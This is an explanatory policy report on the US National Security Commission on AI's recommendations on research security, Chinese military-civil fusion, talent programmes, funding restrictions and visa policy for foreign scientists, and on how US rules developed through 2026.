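# The National Security Commission on AI on Research Security and Academic Ties with China

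## What was the commission, and what danger did it see in research ties with China?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal commission that advised Congress and the President on artificial intelligence and national defence. It delivered its final report on 1 March 2021. The report runs to more than 700 pages, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, and most of it deals with the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the technology contest with China. A small part deals with universities, where the commissioners had two aims that were in some tension. They wanted stronger research security, meaning measures against the theft of research, its covert steering, or its transfer to a foreign military, but they also wanted the country to admit and keep many more foreign scientists, including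 Chinese scientists.

Congress created the commission in 2018 through section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, one of the annual laws that set US defence policy. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the law called for recommendations to "advance the development" of AI, machine learning and related technologies for national security. It also directed the commission to examine investment in basic research, workforce and training, and trends in international cooperation, so the commission's work extended to graduate students and university grants.

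Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members listed in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* include Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie and José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University. Schmidt and Work wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners reached consensus on the final text, so its positions on China and universities are those of all 15.

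The report has 16 chapters in two parts. Chapters 1 to 8 cover defence and intelligence, and chapters 9 to 16 cover what the commission called "winning the technology competition". Each chapter gives the main recommendations, and an accompanying Blueprint for Action sets out specific steps for Congress, the President and named agencies. The commission also drafted legislative text and executive orders. The two chapters relevant to academic ties with China are chapter 10, "The Talent Competition", and chapter 14, "Technology Protection". In chapter 10, the commission argues for admitting more foreign scientists. Chapter 14 starts with export controls and the screening of foreign investment, and covers universities only in its second half. A footnote to its passage welcoming Chinese doctoral students refers the reader to chapter 10.

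### Military-civil fusion

Much of the worry about universities stems from military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of making civilian science and industry serve the armed forces, and vice versa. In its 2020 explainer *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, the US State Department described it as a Communist Party strategy to turn the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, into a "world class military" by 2049, partly by acquiring research and intellectual property from abroad.

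Less than three weeks after the commission reported, Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a more detailed account in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weinstein, 2021). She explained that Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in 2014 and 2015. Under it, civilian firms and institutes "spin on" their technology to the military, and defence laboratories "spin off" theirs to the market. Universities take part in both. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of seven Chinese universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", oversaw ten wholly owned subsidiaries through a holding company. In August 2020 the US government put one of them on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions, for acquiring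 and trying to acquire American goods in support of PLA programmes.

American universities also do military research and hold investments. Kania (2023) noted that parts of the Chinese strategy openly copy US initiatives, though the strategy is far more ambitious and extends to data, capital and personnel. Weinstein responded to the comparison by saying that Chinese universities are much more beholden to their government than American universities are to theirs.

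An American professor can see almost none of this in an ordinary partnership. Suppose a Chinese colleague proposes a joint paper on image recognition. The colleague's department may do no defence work, or the university may own a company that does a good deal of it, and the method in the paper would work equally well in a hospital or a drone. Northwestern Polytechnical is an easy case because its defence role is well known. Weinstein also named the holding companies of Tsinghua and Peking universities as heavily involved in defence research and production, and those two universities are among the most common partners for Western scientists. The commission added that visiting scholars from PLA institutions sometimes give an alternative name for their home institution that doesn't sound military.

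Fusion was also much less complete than its official descriptions suggest. Weinstein called it "far from completion". She cited a Chinese analysis that put the share of defence-derived technologies reaching commercial use at 15 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in developed countries, and she described licensing rules that kept many new private firms out of military work. An American university can therefore infer little from the national policy about whether a particular laboratory passes its results to a weapons programme, and needs evidence about the laboratory itself.

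### Fundamental research and the 1985 rule

Any attempt to restrict such partnerships runs into a Cold War rule, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results firms or governments ordinarily restrict.

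The policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". When national security requires control over federally funded research, the government controls it by classifying it. Before awarding a grant, the funding agency has to decide whether the work should be classified, and it reviews its grants periodically afterwards. The directive forbids any other restriction on conducting or reporting unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

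*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique of the exception, described a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that the administration could use to reassert control.

NSDD-189 drew on a National Academy of Sciences study begun in 1982 under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study found that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a "minor contributor". The directive accepted that finding and warned that a more significant problem might develop as universities, government and industry drew closer together. By 2021 the commission thought that such a problem had arisen with China. It still wanted the State Department to promote the directive's principle abroad, and did not ask for the directive to be repealed.

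### The diagnosis in chapter 14

NSCAI's chapter *Technology Protection* treats out-innovating competitors as the main part of any US technology strategy and protection as secondary. But it warns that the American lead is narrowing and that foreign efforts to acquire American know-how are growing. It identifies China as the largest concern and Russia as an aggressive collector on a smaller scale. The commissioners described a Chinese campaign to become a "science and technology superpower" by 2050, which uses legal and illegal means and targets both American companies and research institutions.

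They then named three channels through which China exploits open research.

The first is cyber intrusion, and the commission called protection against it perhaps the most important layer of security. It reasoned that in many fields a thief who copies laboratory data still has to build something from it, but in AI, stolen training data or a stolen trained model is close to the finished product.

Talent recruitment means efforts that a foreign government organises, manages or funds to recruit scientists, engineers or students. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) describes a "part-time" model in which a scientist keeps a post in the United States and accepts a second affiliation in China. The contract may require the scientist to credit patents to the Chinese institution even when American money paid for the work. Some participants train further recruits or reproduce their US-funded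 research in a Chinese laboratory.

The third channel is the manipulated partnership, in which an American university works with a Chinese university without knowing that its partner has ties to the PLA, and ends up contributing to Chinese military research.

The commission's most serious charge was that China is in effect "using American taxpayers' dollars to fund its military and economic modernization" through these channels. A federal agency pays for a project, the results or skills reach China through one of the channels, and under military-civil fusion the PLA can use them.

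But the commissioners also warned that careless countermeasures could harm American competitiveness and scientific progress worldwide. Countering the Chinese Communist Party, they wrote, "does not require severing most ties" between the two countries' research communities. They argued that American scientists benefit from staying in touch with leading work in China, and that the United States benefits from Chinese doctoral students, 85 to 90 per cent of whom stay after they graduate. The word "most" leaves open which ties should be cut and who would decide.

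### How good was the evidence?

The commission cited JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) for the claim about the three channels. The National Science Foundation had commissioned the study from JASON, a group of elite scientists who advise the US government and who were anonymous in this case. The passage the commission quoted describes poor transparency, lack of reciprocity in collaborations, and failures to report commitments and conflicts of interest. These are problems of research integrity, the honest conduct of research. They fit the talent programmes well and the partnerships fairly well, but the passage doesn't mention hacking or weapons.

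JASON was also more cautious than chapter 14 about the size of the problem. Its members found "enough verified instances to warrant concern", a phrase quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, but they judged the problem's scope and scale "poorly defined", according to the American Institute of Physics. They opposed new restrictions on fundamental research and thought it neither feasible nor desirable to control whole areas of it beyond the mechanisms of NSDD-189. The commission's warning against overreaction is close to JASON's, but its confidence about the size of the threat must come from another source.

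A footnote to the January draft gives better support for the taxpayer charge. The journal *Nature* had found more than 12,000 papers from 2015 to 2019 that researchers in the United States wrote with researchers at the Seven Sons. On papers that declared funding from the National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation, 499 authors listed both an American institution and one of the Seven Sons. So researchers tied to Chinese defence universities did appear fairly often on papers backed by American public money. These figures can't be combined into a rate, because the first is a count of papers and the second a count of people. Nor do they show that the PLA gained anything it could not have read in the journals. Any real loss would be in what a paper leaves out, such as technique, training, unpublished data and influence over what the laboratory studied next, which a count of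 co-authors does not measure.

Later evidence is also only a count of affiliations. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that over 700 publications from Pentagon-funded research, just over half of those reviewed, involved partners affiliated with China's defence research and industrial base. The charge is much more embarrassing for Washington because the defence budget paid for the research.

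### The $300 billion to $600 billion figure

The best-known figure in chapter 14 is the $300 billion to $600 billion a year that it claims Chinese theft of US technology costs the country. Its source, cited in a footnote, is a February 2020 *Guardian* article quoting William Evanina, then the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The Business Standard's *Top US officials to spotlight Chinese spy operations, pursuit of American secrets* quotes him as referring to "the theft of American trade secrets by China". The commission applied the same range more broadly, to include evasion of export controls and commercial deals that give access to intellectual property. Evanina's own figure also varied, and ASIS International's *An Unfair Advantage* gives it as nearly $500 billion.

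Mark Cohen, a lawyer who had served as the US intellectual-property attaché in Beijing, traced the range in China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019). Much of it seems to come from a private body, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. That group, the IP Commission (2017), added up three kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | Low estimate | High estimate |
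|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | not given |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | not given |
| Theft of trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Published total | $225 billion | $600 billion |

Trade secrets make up most of the total at either end of the range, and that entry is just 1 to 3 per cent of US gross domestic product. Cohen quoted the economist Stephen Roach, who called the evidence flimsy and the method "dubious 'proxy modeling'", since it infers the value of stolen secrets from things like drug trafficking and corruption. The total also covers theft by anyone, anywhere. People have attributed most of it to China using customs data, in which China and Hong Kong account for 87 per cent of the counterfeit goods seized at the US border. As Cohen pointed out, you can't tell who steals trade secrets from a share of seized goods.

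Official attempts to measure the loss more carefully produced smaller estimates or none at all. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 2010 that infringement in China had cost American firms $48.2 billion, with a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The Government Accountability Office concluded the same year that it could not produce its own estimate for counterfeiting and piracy. Cohen nonetheless thought the large figures indicated a real and lasting injury that is otherwise hard to calculate, which seems fair.

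The figure is almost useless for judging losses from universities. It has no entry for academic research or AI. Its largest component is company secrets, while fundamental research is by definition work that scientists ordinarily publish. Theft from American business could cost $600 billion a year even if campuses lost almost nothing, and a grave campus problem might barely add to the total. The figure appears a few lines above the three channels, which makes them seem large even though nobody had measured their scale.

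### From the January draft to the final text

On the day of the commission's final vote, Reuters reported that it had added a new section on university research to its recently published draft. The story, which ran in Inquirer News as *US doubles down on protecting university research from China* (2021), is right that something was new, but the commission's account of the danger was not. The January draft already contains the passage on research protection almost word for word, including the three channels, the taxpayer charge and the sentence about not severing most ties. It also outlines the main remedies, including the special review, which is a case-by-case visa check for advanced students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions.

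The draft has no Blueprint for Action, and its table of contents stops at chapter 16. Reuters described a database to flag risky partners. That proposal appears in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for chapter 14 but not in the draft chapter, so the Blueprint is very probably the "new section" that Reuters meant. The Blueprint also adds a proposal to make people who recruit Americans for foreign talent programmes register as foreign agents.

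The wording also became stronger in one place. In January the commissioners wrote that "many" Chinese talent programmes contradict American norms of research integrity. The Blueprint makes the same charge against China's talent-recruitment plans without the word "many".

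## What did the commission want done to protect university research?

In the Blueprint for chapter 14, NSCAI mainly asked the government to provide information and help. Officials would tell universities which foreign partners were risky, record researchers' foreign ties in one standard format, and support better computer security. The universities would then choose their own partners. Even the recommendation to limit collaboration with people and institutions tied to the PLA called only for a database and a visa review, neither of which would have stopped an American professor from working with a Chinese institute.

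The federal government has since gone much further. By late 2026 the Pentagon was refusing to fund fundamental research done with any institution on any of 13 federal lists. But several of the rules behind that change are older than the commission's report, so not all of them resulted from it.

### A clearinghouse, a single grant system and an advisory centre

The commission wanted Congress to start by passing the Academic Research Protection Act, a House bill from 2020. The bill would have created a National Commission on Research Protection and a clearinghouse, overseen by the Director of National Intelligence, to gather and share public information about foreign threats to universities. It would also have required the State and Commerce Departments to give universities clearer guidance on export controls, and the FBI to plan how to share warnings with them.

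The commission wanted all federal agencies that award research grants to share a single application process and database. When agencies keep separate records, it is hard to spot a scientist who reports a Chinese appointment to one agency but leaves it off a form for another. With a shared database, software could flag the mismatch.

The bill had already expired when the commission endorsed it, because the Congress that introduced it ended in January 2021. The government still had no single grant system in 2025. That September, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that the Pentagon had no central portal even for its own fundamental research proposals, and that some of the department's research-security offices could not see their own component's grant records. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, a study for the American non-profit Center for Research Security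 & Integrity (CRSI), Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) still recommended a central federal body to hold every agency's grant applications.

The commission also asked Congress to sponsor a university-affiliated research centre, a kind of laboratory that a university runs for the government under a long-term arrangement. Its staff would advise universities on particular decisions, so a small university with no Chinese-speaking analysts could ask them for help. They would also maintain databases and risk-assessment tools, write training materials, publish regular studies of foreign influence and carry out independent investigations.

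The closest match to the commission's proposal is the SECURE Center, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds through an agreement with a group of universities. Congress called for an information-sharing organisation of this kind in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law that subsidised American chip factories and expanded science programmes. The centre does much of the advisory work that the commission described, but this doesn't show that the commission inspired it. Stoff and colleagues found that researchers at six of the centre's 11 universities had each written at least ten papers with Chinese defence laboratories since 2019. They call this a systemic failure, which seems too strong, since large research universities publish a great deal with many partners. But these papers do make the centre a less convincing judge of other universities' partnerships.

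### Talent programmes and disclosure

The commission regarded China offering American scientists good jobs as legitimate competition, but it objected to concealed contracts and to terms that, in the FBI's assessment, often reward participants for sending their American research to China. It therefore wanted disclosure, which JASON had called "our main defense against foreign influence".

NSCAI's *Chapter 14* praises section 223 of the defence authorisation act for the 2021 fiscal year, in which Congress had already required applicants for federal research money to disclose their outside and foreign support. In January 2021, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which set research-security policy for all the funding agencies. The commission can't take credit for either measure, since both came before its final report.

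The commission's own proposals were about enforcement. It wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to make grant forms uniform and machine-readable, and Congress to pay for compliance staff at each agency to check them, as the National Institutes of Health had begun to do.

The disclosure forms are now largely in place. In a joint letter to Congress, AAU and APLU (2025), the two associations that represent most large American research universities, listed common disclosure forms, certifications and training among existing safeguards. The CHIPS and Science Act went further than disclosure by barring members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. Checking has lagged behind. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when the awards were conditional on measures to reduce risk.

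The Select Committee on the CCP was still asking for stronger monitoring in October 2026, when it published *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research*. With the report, it released more than 700 pages of records from the NSF's inspector general on undisclosed Chinese appointments, pay and talent contracts. In some cases the concealment lasted for years and spanned several institutions. Investigators can evidently find people who hide these ties, but the records can't show how many others they missed.

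NSCAI's most unusual proposal was for Congress to extend the Foreign Agents Registration Act to anyone who helps recruit Americans for a foreign talent programme. The Act makes certain people who work for foreign governments register with the Justice Department. The department would also publicly identify recruitment networks in the United States, and people and organisations could appeal.

The commission acknowledged in a footnote that Congress would first need a clear definition. The one it borrowed is broad enough to cover a German state fellowship for American postdocs. AAU and APLU did not include registration of recruiters among the safeguards they described as in force in 2025, and the rules they described apply to scientists and universities.

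### Cybersecurity

The commission put cybersecurity first because a stolen model or dataset is close to a finished product. A trained model is a file of numbers that took expensive computing, carefully prepared data and many failed attempts to produce. Copying it takes minutes, and the thief can run the model at once or adapt it to another task. Stolen training data is nearly as useful, since collecting and labelling it is often the slow part. But this argument applies only to models and data that a laboratory keeps private, and many university groups publish theirs.

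The commission wanted grant agencies to reward universities that follow the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to make all grant recipients show periodically that they follow good practice. Government laboratories would face regular audits and have to encrypt critical data. The FBI would send universities anonymised warnings of attacks as they happened, and the Department of Homeland Security would help universities share threat information as much as it helps banks. The Office of Science and Technology Policy would arrange commercial cloud credits so that laboratories doing sensitive work could rent secure storage without a large investment.

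NSPM-33 covers part of this by requiring universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a research-security programme with a cybersecurity component. It does not provide the money the commission wanted to go with that requirement. Congress was still at an early stage on shared secure computing in December 2025, when it asked the Pentagon to study the feasibility of secure facilities and networks on campuses, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

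### Allies

American rules alone would still leave China able to recruit in many other countries. The commission cited research showing that two-thirds of the overseas professional associations that transfer technology to China are outside the United States. About a third of the scientists in Thousand Talents, China's best-known recruitment programme, are also outside the United States, mainly in Britain, Germany and Singapore.

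The commission wanted an annual meeting of allied education, science and industry ministers, and talks on how to reduce harmful collaboration with People's Liberation Army institutions. It also wanted the Justice Department and the FBI to share information on threats and coordinate enforcement with other countries. Five years later, Stoff and colleagues reported that even close US allies still disagreed on how to judge risk and which partnerships to restrict.

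### The database and the Pentagon's list

NSCAI asked the Director of National Intelligence to build a searchable public database of universities and other organisations with a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual-property theft or cyber espionage. The database would help researchers recognise military institutions that use harmless-sounding English names. Organisations could appeal against being included.

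Universities instead have the "1286 list", which the Pentagon publishes under section 1286 of the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. The same act created the commission, so the list can't have been the commission's idea. It names malign talent programmes and foreign institutions that the Pentagon has confirmed as engaging in problematic activity. Programme managers originally used it, with a risk matrix, to review proposals one at a time.

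The limit has since become a ban. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) says that from the 2026 fiscal year it may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any institution on the latest list. McKenzie (2025) reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* that Congress had extended the limit by a year in December 2025 and kept the department's power to grant waivers case by case.

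In July 2026 the Pentagon added more than 25 institutions in China, Russia and Iran to the list, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the University of Illinois. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reported that Fudan University was also added and that the restrictions now reached beyond military-linked institutions.

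Other rules tightened at about the same time:

- The Pentagon's risk matrix went from four restricted lists to 13 in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The ban covers employees of listed institutions and equipment from them, though officials told universities that the equipment rule applies to individual projects and future awards, as Northwestern University's *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research* explains.
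- The NSF moved in July 2026 from approving projects with restricted institutions case by case to banning them, as Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported.
- In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. They had until the end of the month.

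The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October. Universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP.

The commission meant its database to inform a university's judgement, whereas a list that cuts off money replaces that judgement. The commission's proposed right of appeal matters much more with such a list, because an institution listed by mistake now loses its American partners as well as some of its reputation. Congress has also ordered something closer to the original idea. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires an annual report on Chinese influence operations to include an updated list of Chinese universities that do military research or host military laboratories.

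### What a computer-vision lab would learn

Suppose a professor runs a computer-vision laboratory on a Pentagon grant. A Chinese "Institute of Visual Information" proposes a joint paper on tracking small objects in video, and offers to send a doctoral student and pay the professor for a summer post. The institute belongs to a defence university, but only its Chinese name makes this clear.

The commission's database would help a professor check a Chinese laboratory if its analysts had already matched the laboratory's English alias to its Chinese name. The professor could then type in the alias and find the parent university in about a minute. English names often leave out a laboratory's defence link. Of the 45 Chinese defence laboratories that Stoff and colleagues studied, only two used the word "defense" in any English version of their names.

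The search would miss a new alias or a scientist who wrote from the university's ordinary computing department. A weapons laboratory that has only published openly with foreigners may have no history of theft or improper transfer, so it might not meet the entry test. Some cases are hard even for specialists. Stoff and colleagues classed the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy, at Central South University, as a national defence laboratory because of its work for the PLA, but they could find no current authoritative source that describes it as one.

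Disclosure rules would reveal the summer post if the professor reported it. Otherwise, someone would have to find it by comparing the disclosure form with other records, which is why the commission wanted compliance staff. The joint paper might involve no money or appointment to report. The student might not be reviewed, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found in 2025 that Pentagon reviewers did not examine foreign students unless they were listed as key personnel. A partnership that began after the award could also go unnoticed.

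Under the 2026 rules, the Pentagon grant could not fund the work if the institute or its parent university were on one of the 13 lists. If neither were listed, the professor would again have to judge whether the tracking method had military uses, which cannot be looked up in any database.

### Two counts of continuing collaboration

Two later studies measured how much American researchers still work with Chinese defence institutions. One of them, *Fox in the Henhouse* by the House Select Committee on the CCP, examined about 1,400 papers, linked to more than 300 grants, that were published between June 2023 and June 2025, acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. About 700 of them, or half, involved Chinese defence institutions. The share would be much smaller among all Pentagon-funded papers, because the committee looked only at those written with Chinese partners.

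The committee's strongest evidence is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor, who had also worked on Pentagon-funded research, helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Chinese officials may have exaggerated the benefit, but the document at least concerns what China gained, which a count of papers can't show.

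Stoff and colleagues used a narrower definition of a defence partner. They started with more than 200 known or suspected Chinese defence laboratories and searched a publication database for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 with at least one author at one of them and one in the United States. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, whose American and Chinese contributors may never have dealt with each other. Then they checked which laboratories the Chinese government designates for defence work.

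That left 1,793 articles and 45 laboratories. Of the articles, 313 acknowledged US federal funding, from grants totalling $943.5 million. The NSF provided nearly 72 per cent of that money.

The dollar figure adds up the value of whole grants, so a grant that produced 20 papers counts in full even if only one of them had a co-author at a defence laboratory. It is possible that none of the money went to China. The authors note that the total is incomplete because some papers don't name their grants. They call publication data "a crude measure" of what happens inside a collaboration, and they did not assess either side's technical progress.

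I find the concentration more informative than the total.

Four laboratories account for nearly 37 per cent of all the articles. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, contributed to 56 of the 313 federally funded articles, and most of its work with defence laboratories came from one senior professor's ties to the powder metallurgy group. A rule aimed at a few dozen named laboratories would therefore cover most of what this study measured. The authors had expected years of warnings and training to produce a fall in 2024 and 2025, but found only a modest one. Papers can appear years after the research is done, and the data end before the bans of 2026, so neither study tests whether those bans work.

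### The stricter bills

Both studies recommended the SAFE Research Act, which Moolenaar introduced in 2025. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with risky entities controlled by a foreign adversary, and denied Pentagon funding to universities that partner with such entities. It would also have required much fuller disclosure of foreign travel, affiliations and collaborations. The House included it in its version of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year.

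AAU and APLU asked Congress to remove the provision. They argued that its definitions were so broad that they would cover any agreement with any university in China, including study-abroad programmes, conferences and work with former students who had gone home because their visas required it. The provision looked back five years, so a scientist could lose funding over a paper that broke no rule at the time. They also objected that it duplicated or contradicted existing disclosure rules, that no committee had debated it, and that agencies were losing the staff who would have to enforce it. They added that cutting ties would leave Americans less able to see where Chinese research was ahead.

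In another letter, the university associations APLU and AAU supported extending the narrower funding limit from the previous year's defence act. Congress took roughly that position in December 2025. McKenzie reported that the final bill kept the one-year extension and left out the SAFE Research Act and two other proposed bans on work with foreign entities of concern.

Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks tried again in May 2026 with the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It forbids anyone to use federal award money for research collaboration with an entity on a government restricted list, or with an individual "associated with" one. The ban covers joint projects, co-authorship, data sharing, visiting posts and joint supervision of students. An agency head may grant a waiver for national security, or for a clearly defined scientific or public-health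 purpose that the researchers can't reasonably achieve otherwise, and must notify Congress within 30 days.

This version meets some of the universities' objections. It has no five-year look-back, it applies to work under a federal award rather than to everything a researcher does, and it relies on existing lists. But it doesn't define "associated with", which could mean a current employee or someone who studied at a listed university ten years ago. It is also stricter on joint papers than the Department of War, which treats co-authorship as useful evidence of risk but not as sufficient reason by itself to refuse a grant. The law firm Choate, in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), expected that universities would have to screen co-authors, visitors and students much more.

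The Select Committee on the CCP answered the critics in October 2026. It rejected the claims that stronger safeguards would harm academic freedom and innovation or impose excessive burdens, and that universities can police themselves. Its new evidence, the inspector general's records, is mostly relevant to the claim about self-policing. The records concern people who hid foreign ties that the rules already required them to report, so they are a good argument for enforcement. The case for banning collaborations that researchers disclose depends more on the CRSI study, where the partners were defence laboratories and the papers were public.

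Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act on 19 October 2026. The next defence authorisation act was also unfinished that month. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

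## Which foreign researchers did it want to admit, and which to screen out?

The commission was much more open to scientists moving to the United States than to joint research. It wanted to offer permanent residence to nearly every foreigner who earns an American doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). It also wanted consular officers to look closely at a smaller group with ties to foreign militaries. Congress has not passed the main green-card proposals, and President Biden kept the blanket visa ban that the commission wanted to replace with case-by-case review.

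### Green cards and new visas

In the Blueprint for chapter 10, *The Talent Competition*, the commissioners asked Congress for a National Security Immigration Act. Its first provision would give a green card, which is permanent residence, to any foreign national who meets three conditions:

- a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university, on a programme taught at least partly in person
- a job offer in a STEM field
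- no national security risk to the United States, with vetting by the FBI and the intelligence agencies

These green cards would not count against the annual or per-country limits. The commissioners called the idea "a very aggressive maneuver" to win a larger share of the world's scientists. But the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, expected a similar measure to add a fairly modest 10,000 or so green cards a year, according to CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness*.

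The second, larger provision would have Congress raise the number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year, with an emphasis on STEM and AI. Fewer than half of the existing 140,000 go to workers, because spouses and children count against the same limit, so doubling it would probably admit fewer than 70,000 extra workers a year. The commissioners' main complaint was about the wait. At the 2021 rate, the last Indian in the queue would have received a green card in 2216. While waiting, a worker sponsored by an employer can't easily change jobs or bargain for better pay, and may have to leave the country if the employer withdraws its sponsorship.

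The commission also wanted Congress to create two new visas. An entrepreneur visa would let founders stay for a trial period while they built a company, and officials would judge them partly on the capital they had raised. It would help new PhDs who have no job offer because they want to start a company. An "emerging and disruptive technology" visa would be open to students, researchers, entrepreneurs and technologists in fields the NSF would list every three years.

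Other changes needed no new law. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit, but an applicant must meet three of eight criteria, which favour academics with prizes and publications. The commission wanted immigration officials to lower that threshold and give more weight to work in industry, since some excellent engineers have never published a major paper or finished a degree. It also wanted them to use an existing rule that admits foreign founders, make it easier for skilled workers to change jobs, and look for ways to reissue green cards lost to bureaucratic error, of which there were more than 326,000 by 2009.

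### The argument for taking a rival's scientists

The commissioners thought it was as important for their visa reforms to draw scientists "away from competing countries" as to bring them to the United States. If a Chinese AI researcher stays in California, an American laboratory gains a researcher and a Chinese laboratory loses a potential recruit. They thought this would leave the Chinese Communist Party with two bad choices. It could let its scientists leave and lose their work, or stop them and deny its citizens the chance to study abroad.

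NSCAI's January draft also argued against keeping Chinese students out to prevent theft, calling immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool". American companies that can't hire foreign engineers at home may move their research to where the engineers live, and if that is China, the technology becomes easier to take.

I think the argument is right about a scientist who would otherwise have worked in China, but weaker in other cases. In *US–China STEM Talent “Decoupling”*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Zwetsloot (2020) pointed out that other countries compete for the same people, so someone the United States turns away may go to Canada. The United States also gains less if the Chinese student takes a doctoral place that an equally good applicant would have filled. The evidence on such crowding out is mixed. One study Zwetsloot cited found that Chinese doctoral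 students performed about as well as holders of NSF fellowships, which go to some of the best American students, so equally good replacements may be scarce.

China can also benefit from scientists who spend years abroad. So many have returned from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, that people in China speak of a "Los Alamos club". They probably brought back practical skills that nobody can learn from a paper or steal from a server. Zwetsloot thought it unclear whether China would be more competitive or less if more of its scientists stayed at home, although Chinese officials often complain about losing scientists.

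### The special review and Proclamation 10043

In Chapter 14, NSCAI recommended that the President order special review, a case-by-case visa check, for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to a foreign military or intelligence service. Consular officers would get training, reference material, help from analysts and enough time for the reviews. The commission also proposed a database of institutions, which would presumably have been one of the officers' main tools.

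An endnote calls the review an update to *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), signed in May 2020. The proclamation suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers who have been connected with an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. It exempts undergraduates, green-card holders, spouses of citizens and green-card holders, and people whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion. Officials may also make exceptions in the national interest.

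| | Proclamation 10043 | Special review |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China | Several "designated countries of concern" |
| Relevant ties | Past or present study, research or employment, or current funding | Not defined |
| Usual result | Refusal, unless an exemption applies | A decision on the risk each person poses |
| Penalty for concealment | Priority for deportation | A ban on entry |

The commission did not list the countries. In the same chapter, its proposal on foreign investment names China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea and Syria, so a similar list seems likely.

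The entry ban would apply to anyone who had intentionally hidden an affiliation. This penalty works much better if officers review each case than if they refuse everyone with certain affiliations. An applicant who would be refused automatically for disclosing four years at a defence university has little to lose by leaving it out. If officers weigh the whole case, the same applicant could disclose it and still be admitted, and would risk a permanent ban by hiding it. Officers would still have to prove intent, which is hard when a Chinese military institute itself uses a harmless-sounding English name.

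### An applicant from a defence university

Suppose a student has a degree in AI from Beihang University in Beijing, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense. She wrote her thesis on reading medical scans and has never worked in a weapons laboratory. An American university offers her a doctoral place, and she hopes to stay in the United States afterwards.

Under Proclamation 10043, the consulate would probably refuse her a visa. She studied at a university that supports military-civil fusion, she is applying for graduate study, and AI is almost certainly a relevant field. Her thesis doesn't matter unless an official grants an exemption. If she had studied law at the American university instead, the proclamation would probably not have barred her.

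Under the special review, her file would go to a trained officer because of her Beihang degree. The officer could ask which laboratory she worked in, who paid for her studies and whether she owed anyone service in return. If her answers were good, she would get the visa. Five or six years later she would have a doctorate and perhaps a job offer from an American hospital company. Together, these would meet two of chapter 10's three conditions.

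The last condition is that she poses no security risk, and here the chapters could conflict. The FBI would see the same Beihang degree, and if it treated that degree as a risk, the United States would send home a scientist it had just spent years training. American money probably paid for that training, since universities and federal research grants support 91 per cent of STEM doctoral students. By the commission's own reasoning, sending her home would be close to the worst possible result, because China would get her back with better skills.

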